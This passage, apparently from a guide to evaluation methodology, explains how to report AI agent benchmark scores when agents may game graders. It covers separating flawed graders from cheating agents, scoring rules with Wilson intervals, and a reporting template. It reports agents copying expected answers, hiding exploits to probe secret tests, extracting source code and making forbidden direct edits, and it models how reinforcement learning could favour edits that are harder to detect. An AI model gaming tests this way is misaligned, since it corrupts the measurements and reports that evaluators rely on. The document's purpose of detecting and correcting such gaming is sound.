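Shi and colleagues treat a grader that agents can game and an agent that games it as separate findings. They advise repairing the grader and flagging the agent, and never treating "a weak rubric as proof of cheating". In one of their examples, most of the credit for a data-cleaning task came from matching a set of expected files. An agent could have scored well by reproducing the values in them, but the flaw alone doesn't show that any agent did. In another example, an agent had to write two financial risk reports, and its recorded actions show that it opened the expected answers and copied them word for word.

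A report should therefore match each claim to the evidence for it:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The evaluator accepts a direct edit | A direct-edit run that passes |
| An agent made a direct edit in this run | The recorded action, or a changed value that the application can't account for |
| The agent broke a rule | The recorded action and the rule in its instructions |

BenchJack's attacks, for example, support only the first claim, because a script took the place of the model.

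A reviewer can decide whether a score is valid without knowing what the agent understood. CAISI's *Background* measures validity against the evaluator's intent and treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate issue. But the distinction matters when a report describes the agent's conduct. CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt didn't tell agents that they had to use the specified vulnerability, so when GPT-4o crashed the server, its pass was invalid but it hadn't broken a rule. The new prompt says that causing the outcome in another way, such as a denial-of-service attack, counts as a failure. With the clearer prompts, CAISI's reviewer models also raised fewer false alarms.

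### When the evaluator also supplies training rewards

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so once an agent happens on a direct edit that the evaluator accepts more reliably than honest attempts, training should favour it.

An invented calculation shows how fast this could happen. Suppose 5% of an agent's runs use a direct edit that always passes, and honest attempts pass 40% of the time. After each round, the developer trains the agent to reproduce the mixture of routes among its passing runs. If d is the share of runs with a direct edit and a is the honest pass rate, the next share is

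d′ = d / (d + (1 − d)a)

| Training rounds | Runs with a direct edit | Runs that pass | Runs that pass honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 43% | 38% |
| 1 | 12% | 47% | 35% |
| 2 | 25% | 55% | 30% |
| 3 | 45% | 67% | 22% |
| 4 | 67% | 80% | 13% |

The score nearly doubles while honest completions fall by about two thirds. Real training would probably also improve the agent's honest work, which this calculation leaves out. If a route check caught 90% of the direct edits, those edits would earn a reward less often than honest attempts, and the share of edits would fall from 5% to about 1% in the first round. Only edits the check missed would still earn a reward, so continued training might favour edits that are harder to detect.

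The measured evidence is less direct. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares two models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mainly from examples, had an exploit rate of 0.6% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which then learned through reinforcement learning, had one of 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap appeared in all four task families. But all of the two models' later training differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, much less that of rewards based on final state. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show the same pattern, with the same limitation.

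Anthropic also ran an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from Opus 4.6's training and found that unrequested workarounds were among the most common kinds of concerning behaviour. The review doesn't show that flawed rewards caused them. Shi and colleagues argue that grader errors directly degrade a model trained on them, which is plausible, but their post contains no training experiment. None of these sources reports a direct test, which would train the same model twice on the same tasks, once with an evaluator that accepts direct edits and once with one that rejects them, and then compare the two resulting models on new tasks.

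### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even when reviewers agree on which runs involved cheating, the score depends on how they count those runs. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered an extreme case when measuring the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same harness.

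| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures can understate ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives credit for work that the model may be unable to do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

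METR's examples involve leaked information. In one, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the answer. But evaluators reporting on direct edits have to make the same choice between failing, discarding and accepting the affected runs.

### 200 runs scored three ways

In a hypothetical benchmark, an agent attempts each of 200 tasks once and reaches the correct final state in 120 runs. Reviewers read all 200 runs and find that the agent made a forbidden direct edit in 30 of the passing runs and none of the failing ones. The score is 120/200 (60%) if only the final state counts, and 90/200 (45%) if runs with a forbidden edit count as failures.

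For k passes in n runs, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson method gives this 95% confidence interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Scoring rule | Passes | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 120 of 200 | 60% | 53.1% to 66.5% |
| Outcome and route | 90 of 200 | 45% | 38.3% to 51.9% |
| Runs with a forbidden edit discarded | 90 of 170 | 52.9% | 45.5% to 60.3% |

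The choice of scoring rule can change how agents rank. Suppose a second agent passes 104 of the 200 tasks and uses a forbidden edit in two of them. It scores below the first agent on outcome alone (52% against 60%), but above it when passes that used a forbidden edit count as failures (51% against 45%).

The intervals account only for sampling error and assume that the 200 runs are independent. If the runs were four attempts at each of 50 tasks, attempts at the same task would tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.5 between those attempts, the 200 runs would give only as much information as about 80 independent runs, and the interval around 45% would widen to between 34.6% and 55.9%.

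The intervals also don't account for mistakes in the review. If the reviewers found only 90% of the forbidden edits, there were probably about 33, and the score should be 43.5%. Incomplete traces may also leave some routes unclear. If eight of the 90 accepted passes have incomplete traces, the score lies between 41% and 45%, depending on how many of those eight used forbidden edits.

The author can't tell from the 45% how many of the 30 tasks the agent could have done properly, but can find out by removing the access that made the edits possible and running those tasks again. If the agent then completes 12 of them by a permitted route, its total is 102 of the 200 tasks, or 51%. The author should report this figure separately, since the agent had a second attempt at the 30 tasks.

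### A reporting template

This template uses the invented figures above, with further invented details for the review and audit.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Name, version and date |
| Agent | Model, harness, tools and accounts |
| Runs | 200, one per task; none excluded |
| Route rule | Only the application may change graded records; scripted requests allowed; stated in the system prompt |
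| Score by outcome | 120/200 = 60% (53.1% to 66.5%) |
| Score by outcome and route | 90/200 = 45% (38.3% to 51.9%); 41% if all unclear runs fail |
| Passes with a forbidden edit | 30/120 = 25% (18.1% to 33.4%) |
| Passes with an unclear route | 8 |
| Review | All 200 runs; three reviewer models, then one person |
| Null runs | 3 of 200 tasks pass |
| Direct-edit runs | 14 of 60 randomly chosen tasks accept a forbidden edit |
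| Records | Transcripts for 50 tasks published; the rest available on request |
| Outside approval | Anyone with the right to review or block the report |

The last entry matters because evaluators sometimes depend on the company they are evaluating. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR states that the review didn't change its conclusions.

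Published transcripts let other people correct a score when they discover a new loophole. The SWE-bench leaderboard hosts logs of the runs behind its entries. CAISI notes that after users discovered that agents could find future fixes in a project's version history, they could use those logs to assess how the loophole had affected the results.
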